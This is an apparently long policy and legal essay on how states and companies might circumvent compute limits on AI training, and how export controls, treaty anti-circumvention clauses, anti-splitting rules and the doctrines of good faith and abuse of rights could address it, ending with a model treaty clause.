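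"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and just over a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵.

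The drafters expected operators to divide the work, so the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. That should cover a training run spread over several sites. It would not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and trains a different model at each, or uses all ten to answer customers' questions. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

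A company could also try to change its nationality. The test depends on where the headquarters is, so a Chinese start-up that moved its head office and parent company to Singapore might no longer meet it, even with the same founders and engineers. Some of these moves are genuine, and a drafter could distinguish them by adding a test of where the directors and most of the research staff work.

The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies whose suppliers file reports. The US says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Singapore was still studying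 the details. Malaysia said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls.

China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because Malaysia has not agreed to ban Chinese customers, and the United States claims the right to decide whom a Malaysian data centre may serve based on where the centre's chips came from.

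The rule was in force by early December, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale had until 17 February to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The House has passed a bill to write control of remote access into statute, but it has not become law. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would do no more than let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

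Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably delay the company's next models. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that within days of the rule, lenders had slowed four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving Chinese companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Chinese developers might train models at home and run them on overseas chips. It is too early to know how much computing power they will lose.

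### The 50% ownership rule

American export controls also restrict sales to companies named on lists. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and a supplier could sell to the subsidiary until officials listed it too. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own at least half. If two listed companies hold 30% and 25% of a joint venture, the rule covers it.

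An ownership threshold is easy to check when the share register is accurate, but owners can avoid it by holding 49% and keeping control through board seats, loans or a contract for all the output. A test of actual control would cover those arrangements but lead to more disputes. The two tests work well together if the rule automatically covers companies at or above 50% ownership and covers those below it when the owner has actual control.

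The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China said it would keep its export controls on 16 American entities suspended for two more months, citing trade talks with the US, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). When a government uses its anti-circumvention rule as a bargaining chip and suspends it for months at a time, listed companies gain time to reorganise.

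### Output used in the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to foreign systems if their output is "used in the Union". Suppose a Berlin employer sends videos of its staff to a contractor outside the EU, which scores their emotions and emails back the results. The software never enters the EU, but the employer uses its output there, so the Act's ban can still apply. Recital 22 says the provision is meant to prevent circumvention. It also refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, which would protect a contractor that did not know where its results would be used.

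This basis for jurisdiction suits a ban on using AI better than a ban on creating it. It covers AI systems but not general-purpose models as such, so it does not apply to a foreign laboratory that trains a dangerous model and sells nothing in Europe.

The provision is already in force, but collecting a fine from a company without European assets may be difficult. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million under the EU's privacy law, which also applies to some foreign companies. Clearview, which had no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

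### Do strict rules drive work abroad?

Opponents of strict rules often argue that companies will leave. Rema Hanna tested a version of this claim in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), using data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act amendments imposed tougher rules on polluting plants in counties with dirty air, so some companies faced much more regulation than others. Hanna compared changes in their foreign operations and estimated that the rules caused regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Heavily regulated companies did not disproportionately choose developing countries when they expanded abroad.

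Clean-air rules moved some production abroad, but far from all of it. The comparison with AI is imperfect. A ban gives companies a stronger reason to leave, because it makes production at home impossible rather than just more expensive. But developers of advanced AI have fewer places to go than steel or chemical companies, because they need things that few countries have.

Chips are the hardest to replace. A small number of factories produce nearly all the most advanced ones, as Barnett points out, so the countries that control those factories and their equipment can restrict supplies to the country a developer moves to. Existing data centres are also concentrated, with almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States in May 2025, according to a Carnegie Endowment study of compute and geopolitics (2026).

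The need for electricity could push some data centres abroad even without a ban. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that a large data centre may need gigawatts of electricity, and that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, although few countries are faster. A company that was leaving for cheaper power could still blame the regulator.

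Skilled staff can move abroad, but there are few of them. Barnett argues that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing, though monitoring them becomes difficult if they move to an uncooperative country. Researchers who can rent computers abroad do not need to move. Large markets also discourage companies from moving, because a company that leaves Europe still has to obey the AI Act to sell there. This does not deter a developer that wants the model for its own use.

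A ban is most likely to push work abroad when one medium-sized country adopts it alone, because developers there could rent computers elsewhere within days. This is much less likely when the countries that make the chips and host most of the data centres share the ban. China's experience supports this view. Export controls did push training abroad, but only to places that could still get American chips, and the financing began to stall within days of the new rule.

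### Non-parties and "jurisdiction or control"

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them, but it can restrict how its members deal with that state. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, prohibits members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties, except those that the members find to be complying with its limits anyway. An AI treaty could restrict trade in chips and rented computing power in the same way, in addition to its general clauses against transfer and assistance. The exception would have to require monitoring, because members could not rely on a non-party's promise about what its data centres are doing.

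Barnett thinks diplomatic pressure might manage a few states that refuse to comply with a ban, but not if they hold large numbers of untracked chips. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips. Exporters should therefore start recording and limiting large sales while negotiations are still under way.

A treaty should require each party to prevent prohibited work that it controls abroad as well as work in its territory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each state to prevent prohibited work within its territory and "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires states to extend their criminal law to their nationals abroad, but only to natural persons, not companies. An AI treaty that copied those words would cover an engineer who moved abroad but could miss the foreign subsidiary that employed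 the engineer. It should also name companies and any entity that they own or control. Such a clause would have obliged Germany to stop the work of its shipyards' design office in The Hague, even though the Netherlands was not bound by the ban.

"Control" needs its own definition for computing. A Singaporean company might operate a data centre in Malaysia for a customer in Beijing who decides what it runs, using American chips over which the United States has some legal power. If the treaty leaves "control" undefined, each of the four governments can say that one of the others has it. The definition should include the practical power to start, direct or stop a computation, whether that power comes from ownership, a lease or a password.

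All four governments would then have duties, and the treaty would have to say who acts first. The host state should, because it can send an inspector or cut off the power the same day. China would have to stop its company from ordering the run again elsewhere. If the host is not a party to the treaty, the duty to act first should pass to the customer's government, while the operator's government should cut off service and the chip supplier's government should cut off further supplies.

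## Writing a clause against circumvention

A government can stop all the prohibited work it controls and still help an ally do it. An anti-circumvention clause forbids this and other ways of getting around an agreement. Some of these clauses are meant to cover every method in one sentence, while others name only one.

### What treaty clauses add

A general duty not to circumvent a rule covers methods that nobody has foreseen. In Article XII of SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", through other states "or in any other manner". The article doesn't define circumvention, so it does little to settle disagreements between the two governments about what counts as circumvention.

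A ban on transfers is narrower but much clearer. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its Article IX forbade both countries to give those systems to other states or deploy them outside their own territory, so neither could get an extra defensive site by building it in an ally's country. An agreed statement extended the ban to blueprints. But the article covered only what the treaty limited. The United States later helped Israel develop Arrow, which it treated as outside the treaty because Arrow defended against shorter-range missiles.

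Article X of the ABM Treaty and Article XIV of the INF Treaty forbid commitments that conflict with the treaty. Under such a clause, making the commitment is itself a breach, so the other side can object before anyone acts on it. In an AI treaty, a similar clause would forbid a government from guaranteeing a foreign customer computing power exempt from inspection. It wouldn't cover an informal understanding to the same effect.

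A ban on assistance leaves a gap if it binds only some of a treaty's members. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to "assist, encourage, or induce" a state without nuclear weapons to make them. The treaty doesn't put the same duty on its other members, so one of them could help another's weapons programme without breaking Article I, though the state receiving the help would break Article II. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Mine Ban Treaty avoid this gap by forbidding every member to assist "anyone" in anything the treaty prohibits its members from doing.

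### SALT II and the cruise missile

The Soviet Union wanted SALT II to include both a general duty not to circumvent the treaty and a ban on transfers. A secret negotiating text of November 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, contains a Soviet article against any action that could lead to the agreement being weakened or circumvented. Another Soviet article would have banned the transfer of strategic weapons, their components and their blueprints. The American cover sheet proposed deleting both articles.

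The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, wanted more than the general duty. He also asked the United States to declare that it would not build up nuclear systems stationed within reach of Soviet territory, and would reduce them. These were mainly American weapons in and around Europe, which the agreement did not limit. Moscow was using a clause against circumvention to reopen a question that the negotiators had left out.

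America's NATO allies worried instead that the treaty would stop them from buying the cruise missiles they wanted, or the technology to make them. A protocol to the treaty, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), barred both sides from deploying land-based or sea-based cruise missiles with a range above 600 km until the end of 1981. *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes the allies' fears that these temporary limits would become permanent and that Moscow would use the general duty to block transfers afterwards. The Soviet Union reportedly held that transferring cruise missiles or their technology in any form would circumvent the treaty.

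In December 1977 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, told the allies that the United States had not committed to withholding the technology and that the limits would end with the protocol. American officials pointed out that the missiles would not be ready to deploy that soon anyway, according to Papers Past's *Some misgivings in Europe*.

The American and Soviet governments do not seem to have agreed on what the clause meant. After talks in Moscow in September 1978, the chief American negotiator, Warnke, told President Carter in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)* that no Soviet official had mentioned the American position on it. This silence let each government sign while keeping its own interpretation of the clause.

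The final treaty kept the general duty, without the word "weakened", and dropped the ban on transfers. In June 1979 the United States told NATO that the clause only stated a duty that every party to an agreement already has, and that existing cooperation would continue. The drafting history supports the American reading, because the Soviet Union would have had little reason to ask for a separate ban on transfers if the general duty already covered them all. The Soviet reading would have been much stronger if a transfer had let an ally hold extra long-range missiles on America's behalf.

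Nobody tested either reading. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both countries said they would comply with it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The first American cruise missiles reached bases in Europe in 1983, after the protocol would have expired, and the United States kept control of them.

### Exempting an existing alliance

The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, explicitly addressed cooperation with allies. It banned commitments that conflicted with the treaty, and an agreed statement banned transfers of treaty-limited weapons to third states. Neither ban applied to "patterns of cooperation" that existed when the two countries signed. The treaty did not name Britain, but everyone understood the exemption to protect Britain's purchases of American submarine-launched missiles under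 a 1963 agreement.

This was better than relying on a general clause, because the Soviet Union knew what it was accepting. But a "pattern" has no size or end date, so the cooperation could grow and still be exempt. The drafters of an AI treaty will face the same problem if one member already trains models in another's data centres. They could list each arrangement by name and state how much computing power it may use and when it must end.

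### Fighting beside an ally that has not joined

The Convention on Cluster Munitions also forbids members to assist anyone in a prohibited act. Several members fight alongside the United States, which has not joined, and they worried that an officer who helped plan a joint operation could be guilty if an American aircraft dropped cluster bombs. Article 21(3) therefore lets members take part in operations with non-members that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". Under Article 21(4), a member still may not use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

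Governments disagree about how much help this allows. Human Rights Watch argues that a member's forces may join the operation but may not deliberately assist with the prohibited act. Canada reads the article more broadly. Its implementing statute lets a Canadian officer in a joint operation direct or authorise an activity that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions. The original bill would also have let Canadians seconded to an ally's forces use the weapons themselves, but the government agreed to remove the word "using".

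Canada's reading has some support in the text, since the ban on requesting the weapons applies only where the member has exclusive control, which implies that some requests are lawful. But Human Rights Watch has the better argument. The article permits cooperation with states that "might" break the ban, which protects an officer who doesn't know what an ally will drop, but not one who knowingly authorises a cluster strike.

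The convention also does not mention transit. In 2024 German journalists reported that American cluster shells for Ukraine had come from a US depot at Miesau in Germany, a member of the convention. Members disagree about whether letting such weapons cross their territory counts as assistance, and whether investing in a manufacturer does. The annotated draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would prevent many such arguments about AI research by listing what counts as help with banned work, including funding, hosting, teaching, publishing and supplying chips.

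### Domestic rules against splitting

Tax officials, bank regulators and competition authorities have dealt with divided transactions for decades. Their rules differ most on whether an authority must prove why someone divided a transaction.

| Rule | What it covers | Must the authority show intent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 13(1) | Splitting an online service to stay below the size thresholds for large platforms | Probably, because the text says "in order to circumvent" |
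| The same Act, Article 13(4) | Any behaviour by a large platform that undermines its main duties | No |
| US merger-notification rule on avoidance devices | Any transaction or device used to avoid notifying a merger | Yes, a purpose of avoiding notification |
| US offence of structuring | Breaking up cash transactions so that a bank does not report them | Yes, a purpose of evading the report, but not knowledge that this is a crime |
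| US rule on related securities offerings | Share sales that qualify for an exemption only if counted separately | Generally no |

An early case of splitting under the EU's Digital Markets Act involved Apple's Safari browser. The Act applies its thresholds to each service, including a minimum of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone browser was large enough to be covered. In September 2023 the European Commission treated them as one service because they had the same purpose, and brought Safari under the Act. Because a good definition of a service settled the question, the Commission did not need the anti-splitting clause or have to prove that Apple had drawn the lines to escape the threshold.

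The merger rule lets American authorities disregard the form of a deal made to avoid notification and apply the law to its substance. In 2016 Toshiba needed cash before its financial year ended, too soon for regulators to approve the sale of its medical-equipment business to Canon. Toshiba sold the voting shares in the business to a newly created company for about $900, and Canon paid $6.1 billion for a non-voting share and options to acquire the business. Canon exercised the options after regulators had cleared the deal.

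The prices made the purpose hard to deny. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle the American case. The payments totaled less than 0.1% of the purchase price, and Canon kept the business. A fine of that size would not deter an AI developer, so the authority would need the power to stop the training run or take custody of the model.

Intent matters more when the penalty is prison. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino $160,000, rode from bank to bank in the casino's limousine, buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction, by five votes to four, because prosecutors had not proved he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid the report. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still prove that a defendant meant to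 evade the report.

The change made convictions easier, but it also put people who had done nothing to conceal a crime at risk. In 2013 the IRS seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a Mexican restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited its takings in amounts below $10,000. Her mother had told her that this saved the bank paperwork. The government dropped the case in 2014, and the IRS announced that it would generally stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone.

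The securities rule can be applied without asking about motive. A company can avoid registering a share sale if it makes only a small private offering, so a promoter may present a large offering as many small ones. In *SEC v. Murphy* (1980), a promoter had financed cable-television systems through about thirty partnerships with some 400 investors in total. A federal appeals court asked whether the sales were part of one financing plan, came at about the same time and raised money for the same purpose. It counted them together, so the exemption no longer applied.

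Since 2021 the securities regulator has normally treated offerings more than thirty days apart as separate, unless they are part of a scheme to evade registration. A similar waiting period would be a bad rule for AI training. Northgate could pause for 31 days between runs without losing any progress, because a model's saved parameters don't change during the pause.

SALT II also avoided questions of motive in its detailed rules. If one cruise missile of a given type could fly more than 600 km, the treaty treated every missile of that type as able to do so. A version of a heavy bomber was exempt from the count only if visible differences showed that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had to add such differences to 31 tanker aircraft within six months. These rules put the burden of proof on the country that knew the aircraft best.

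A clause on AI training should count divided runs together whatever the developer's reason for dividing them, as the securities rule does, but reserve prison for people who divided them to evade the clause, as the structuring offence does. Adding the runs together is not unfair to a developer with an innocent reason for dividing them, provided that the developer can find out the total before starting.

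### Whether a general clause is worth having

Some drafters would leave out the general duty. The US government told its allies that the clause in SALT II added nothing to the law, and treaty law already sets some unwritten limits on evasive conduct. A government can also misuse the clause to accuse a rival of circumvention whenever the rival does something lawful but unwelcome, as Semenov's request suggests. Such an accusation would be more dangerous under an AI treaty along the lines of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That kind of treaty would let a state sabotage another's AI project, as a last resort, on credible evidence that the project aims at superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main articles.

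These are good reasons not to rely on a general clause between two rivals with no judge, but they are weaker where an authority can rule on doubtful cases. The American merger rule does not mention a $900 company with options attached, yet it gave the government grounds to pursue Canon and Toshiba. A list of known tricks would probably have missed their arrangement.

The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains part of a suitable procedure. A state that suspects another must notify it, and the suspected state has five days to explain. An executive council can then investigate and order extra monitoring. A general clause is worth including if it triggers a procedure like this and cannot by itself justify a penalty or an attack.

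### A model clause

The following clause assumes that another article limits the total compute used to train any model and that the treaty sets up an authority to apply the limit. A national law could use the same text with "person" in place of "Party" and without the first sentence of paragraph 5.

1. No Party shall circumvent the limit, through another state or person or in any other manner. Each Party shall hold everyone under its jurisdiction or control to this Article.
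2. All training of a model counts towards its total, whoever carries it out. Anyone who passes on a model shall pass on its total.
3. If a developer, its affiliates or its partners train several models to work as a single product, the Authority shall add their totals together and count shared training once. A developer that says its models are separate products must show it.
4. No Party shall transfer chips, model parameters or training code, or fund, host or otherwise assist training, if it knows or should know that this will help anyone to exceed the limit.
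5. No Party shall accept a commitment that conflicts with this Article. Cooperation listed in the Annex may continue up to the amount and until the date stated there.
6. A developer may ask the Authority before training whether a plan complies, and the Authority shall answer within 30 days. No penalty or countermeasure may rest on paragraph 1 until the Authority has ruled. Courts may imprison only people who meant to exceed or avoid the limit.

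| Words | Precedent | Failure they answer |
|---|---|---|
| "in any other manner" | SALT II, Article XII | The drafters did not foresee the method, as with Canon's options. |
| "jurisdiction or control" | Biological Weapons Convention | German shipyards ran a submarine design office in the Netherlands. |
| "whoever carries it out" | The securities rule, which needs no proof of motive | Northgate's three companies each stop below the limit. |
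| "pass on its total" | Custody records for chips in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A company that modifies a model says it does not know the earlier count. |
| "a single product" | The Commission's decision on Safari | A developer divides one service into several models. |
| "must show it" | SALT II's rule on bomber versions | The authority cannot see how the company designed its models. |
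| "fund, host or otherwise assist" | Chemical Weapons Convention, with a list added | Members of the cluster-munitions treaty dispute whether investment is assistance. |
| "knows or should know" | American export controls | A cloud company avoids asking what its customer is training. |
| "a commitment that conflicts" | ABM Treaty, Article X | A government promises an ally computing power free of inspection. |
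| "the amount and … the date" | START's exemption for existing cooperation | A "pattern of cooperation" grows without limit. |
| "until the Authority has ruled" | The dispute procedure in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A rival uses the general duty as a pretext, or to reopen the bargain. |
| "meant to exceed or avoid" | The structuring offence since 1994 | An innocent person divides work for an ordinary reason. |

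Paragraph 2 is the strictest part. Someone who fine-tunes a model already at 99% of the limit can use only the remaining 1%, even if a stranger used the rest. That is acceptable because 1% of a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is 10²⁵, far more than an ordinary fine-tuner needs. If the limit were as low as 10²⁴, that 1% would be 10²², and the treaty would need a separate rule for models trained before it took effect.

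Paragraph 3 would add together Northgate's three specialist models, but not the two that the hospitals' software firm rents from unrelated suppliers.

The authority should not use paragraph 1 against a developer that stays below the limit by training more efficiently. Otherwise a developer could comply with the limit, hide nothing and still learn afterwards that it had broken the law by training efficiently. The treaty's members should lower the limit instead.

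## Good faith and abuse of rights in treaty law

The United States told its NATO allies that the clause against circumvention in SALT II only stated a duty every treaty party already has. This claim relied on the general law of treaties. If the claim was right, a treaty forbids circumvention even without such a clause.

Suppose two states, Estmark and Veria, agree that neither will carry out "a training run" of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty's purpose, stated in its preamble, is to prevent AI that nobody can control. The treaty doesn't define a run and has no clause against circumvention. Estmark's national laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, saves the parameters and starts another run of the same size from those parameters. After four such runs, the model has been trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

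Veria objects, and its argument goes like this:

1. Estmark must perform the treaty in good faith.
2. Good faith covers the treaty's purpose as well as its words.
3. Training one model in four runs defeats that purpose.
4. Estmark has therefore broken the treaty.

International courts have accepted versions of all three premises. They have seldom reached the conclusion without help from the words of the treaty.

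### The Vienna Convention's rules

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets rules for treaties between states. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Courts nevertheless treat its main rules on interpreting and performing treaties as customary law, which binds states that have not joined.

Veria's first premise is Article 26, which provides that a treaty in force binds its parties and that they must perform it in good faith.

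Under **Article 31**, an interpreter gives the treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any annexes. The interpreter also takes account of later agreements about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that shows the parties agree on it. If both states had restarted saved models for years without complaint, Estmark could argue that they had agreed on what a run was. A majority can't decide the meaning for a state that disagrees. In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement about the treaty's meaning.

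Article 32 lets interpreters consult the negotiating record to confirm a reading, or to choose one when Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or produces an absurd result. The United States relied heavily on the negotiating record when it reinterpreted the ABM Treaty in the 1980s.

Under **Article 18**, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it won't join. The idea is older than the Convention. Cheng's 1953 study, *General Principles of Law as applied by International Courts and Tribunals*, quotes a Greek-Turkish tribunal that found such a duty in the 1920s.

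Cheng also gives an example of what the duty covers. A state signs a treaty that will require it to demilitarise a border zone, then builds a fort there before the treaty takes effect. It harms only itself, because it will have to pull the fort down. If the treaty instead freezes fortifications as they stand, the new fort gives the state a lasting advantage, and building it is bad faith. On this reasoning, a rush to train large models after signing an AI treaty would be bad faith if the treaty let each side keep the models it had, but not if the treaty required their deletion. The comparison is weaker where deletion is required, because a state could hide a copy of a model.

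### Good faith needs an obligation to work on

The first premise helps Veria less than it seems to, though hardly anyone disputes it. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Border and Transborder Armed Actions* (1988), Nicaragua accused Honduras of letting armed rebels operate from its territory. Honduras answered that good faith barred Nicaragua from suing while regional peace talks, the Contadora process, continued. The Court rejected this argument, holding that good faith governs how states create and perform obligations but "is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist".

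Veria therefore has to start from an obligation already in the treaty, and the only candidate is the limit on runs. Estmark will reply that it has kept to that limit four times. The real dispute is whether Veria is asking a tribunal to apply the existing duty properly or to invent a new one, and the phrase "good faith" doesn't resolve it. O'Connor, in *Good Faith in International Law*, found that good faith had no authoritative definition, and that some writers call it the foundation of all law while others dismiss it as a vague moral principle.

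### Purpose against the letter

For the second premise, Veria can cite Cheng, who argues that treaty parties owe each other what they both intended, and that a state therefore may not observe the letter of an agreement while evading it by "indirect means".

That phrase comes from the *Oscar Chinn* case of 1934, which is less encouraging for Veria. Belgium had promised freedom of trade and navigation in the Congo. During the Depression, it made a river-transport company that it controlled cut its charges to almost nothing, and promised to cover the losses. Chinn, a British carrier, went out of business. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, took the principle seriously. But it dismissed Britain's claim because the circumstances of the economic crisis ruled out any idea that Belgium meant to escape its obligations indirectly.

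A 1910 arbitration gave the principle more practical effect. An old treaty let Americans fish off parts of Newfoundland, and Britain claimed the right to regulate the fishery. The tribunal held that Britain could do so without American consent, but only reasonably and in good faith, since otherwise its regulations could have destroyed the Americans' right to fish. The tribunal also recommended that expert commissions decide whether disputed regulations were reasonable.

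The most helpful modern authority for Veria is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a dispute over dams on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a linked system of dams. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental concerns. Czechoslovakia built a substitute on its own side and in October 1992 diverted the river into a bypass canal. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that both states had failed to comply with the treaty, but that their breaches had not ended it. On what the parties should do next, the Court held that the treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions should prevail over its literal application, and that good faith obliged them to apply it reasonably so that its purpose could be realised.

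The Court was using purpose mainly to loosen duties that events had overtaken, such as building a second dam that neither side now needed. It did not use purpose to find a breach by a state that had kept to the text, so this passage, which is almost enough to win Veria's case when quoted alone, is weaker support in context. Slovakia, which had inherited Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute, argued that the substitute came as close as possible to the treaty's purpose. The Court refused to accept the substitute because one state had taken control of a project that the treaty required them to run jointly.

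Two smaller rulings also matter to Veria. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty when it diverted the water, not when it built the works that made the diversion possible. And Hungary acted too early when it gave six days' notice in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty. By analogy, Estmark could build a data centre big enough for a banned run without breaking the treaty, and Veria couldn't terminate the treaty just because it feared that a banned run would follow.

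### Acts that defeat the purpose

Even if good faith protects a treaty's purpose, Veria must still show that Estmark defeated that purpose. The leading decision is the Court's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually called *Nicaragua*. The United States and Nicaragua had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956. In the 1980s the United States mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked ports and oil installations, and in May 1985 it declared a general trade embargo. The Court held, by twelve votes to three, that the attacks and the embargo were calculated to deprive the treaty of its object and purpose.

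The Court did not treat every unfriendly act as defeating the treaty's purpose. It took that purpose to be friendship in the particular fields the treaty covered, not goodwill in general. It did not consider a 90% cut in the American quota for Nicaraguan sugar enough to defeat it.

The Court also found, by the same majority, that the attacks and the embargo broke Article XIX of the treaty, which protected commerce and navigation. The ruling on the treaty's purpose was a separate finding of breach, so it is better authority for Veria than *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, but the United States would have lost on those facts even without that ruling.

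Veria will have difficulty describing the treaty's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent AI that nobody can control, Veria has to show that a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP brings that danger closer, and Estmark may be able to point to controllable models of the same size elsewhere. Veria could choose a narrower purpose, keeping every model below 10²⁵ FLOP, which Estmark's conduct plainly defeats. But Veria would then be assuming what it has to prove, because the parties disagree about whether the limit applies to models or to training runs.

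### Abuse of rights

Veria could concede that Estmark had a right to carry out runs below the limit but argue that Estmark abused it. Lawyers in France, Germany and Switzerland know this idea well from private law. English courts were less receptive. In *Bradford v Pickles* (1895), the House of Lords held that a landowner who diverted underground water from others did nothing unlawful, whatever his motive. French courts had held owners liable in practically identical cases.

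In *The Function of Law in the International Community*, Lauterpacht (1933) made the fullest early case for applying the doctrine of abuse of rights between states. He argued that the community confers legal rights and need not tolerate antisocial uses of them. In his view, the use of a right is abusive when it sacrifices a more important interest to a less important one. Bad intent can matter but isn't required. He thought international courts needed the doctrine more than national courts did because no world legislature could update the law as conditions changed.

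That makes the doctrine attractive for AI, where a definition can become outdated within a year. Governments distrust the doctrine for the same reason, since a judge could later declare unlawful what was lawful when they signed. The French jurist Planiol raised a more basic objection, that the same act can't both comply with the law and violate it. Lauterpacht answered that rights have always had limits, and that courts find new ones by weighing interests.

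Kiss (2006), in *Abuse of Rights*, separates three situations that lawyers put under this name:

- A state uses its right in a way that stops another state enjoying its own, for instance by taking too much from a shared river.
- A state deliberately uses a right for an end other than the one it exists for.
- A state uses a right arbitrarily and injures others without clearly violating their rights.

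Estmark's four runs best fit the description of a right used for the wrong purpose. Kiss also requires an injury, which the state alleging abuse must prove. These requirements would be hard for Veria to meet, because so far it has suffered a greater risk, which is harder to show than a polluted field or an empty river.

A German sale shows how hard it can be to prove an abuse of rights. In December 1919, seventeen days before the Treaty of Versailles took effect, Germany sold a state-owned nitrate factory in Upper Silesia to a private company. Under the treaty, German state property there would pass to Poland if the territory did, so the timing looked suspicious. The Permanent Court held in 1926 that Germany kept the right to sell until the territory changed hands. The sale would have broken the treaty only if Germany had misused that right, and the Court would not presume misuse. It accepted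 that Germany had a legitimate reason to give up a loss-making business. Estmark could offer an equally ordinary explanation for stopping between runs, such as needing to test the model before spending more on it.

### Shrimp, turtles and the law of the sea

Kiss considers *US–Shrimp*, a 1998 trade case, the clearest judicial statement of the doctrine. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles, usually with an escape hatch in the net. World trade rules allow measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, and the World Trade Organization's appeal body agreed that the ban was such a measure. But the United States had negotiated with countries in the Americas and given some of them three years to adapt, while the Asian countries that brought the complaint got about four months. It also turned away shrimp caught with the right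 nets if they came from a country it had not certified.

The appeal body described the ban on abusing rights as one application of good faith and ruled against the United States. The doctrine helped the judges explain the trade rules, but the rules' own ban on using an exception to practise "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" was enough to decide the case. The United States then made the scheme more flexible, negotiated seriously with the Asian countries, and won the second round of the dispute in 2001.

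Negotiators wrote the doctrine of abuse of rights into Article 300 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. States must use their rights under the convention "in a manner which would not constitute an abuse of right". Later fisheries agreements repeat the duty in similar words.

Article 300 has produced modest results in litigation. In *M/V Louisa* (2013), Saint Vincent and the Grenadines relied on it after Spain detained a ship and arrested people connected with it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that the article could not serve as a basis for the claims and dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. In *M/V Norstar* (2019), Italy had asked Spain to arrest a Panamanian tanker for supplying fuel to yachts on the high seas. Panama won on freedom of navigation, but ITLOS held that it had failed to prove bad faith under Article 300. A drafter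 who copies Article 300 into an AI treaty should therefore expect it to strengthen the treaty's other articles but not to make up for a missing one.

### The case for holding states to their words

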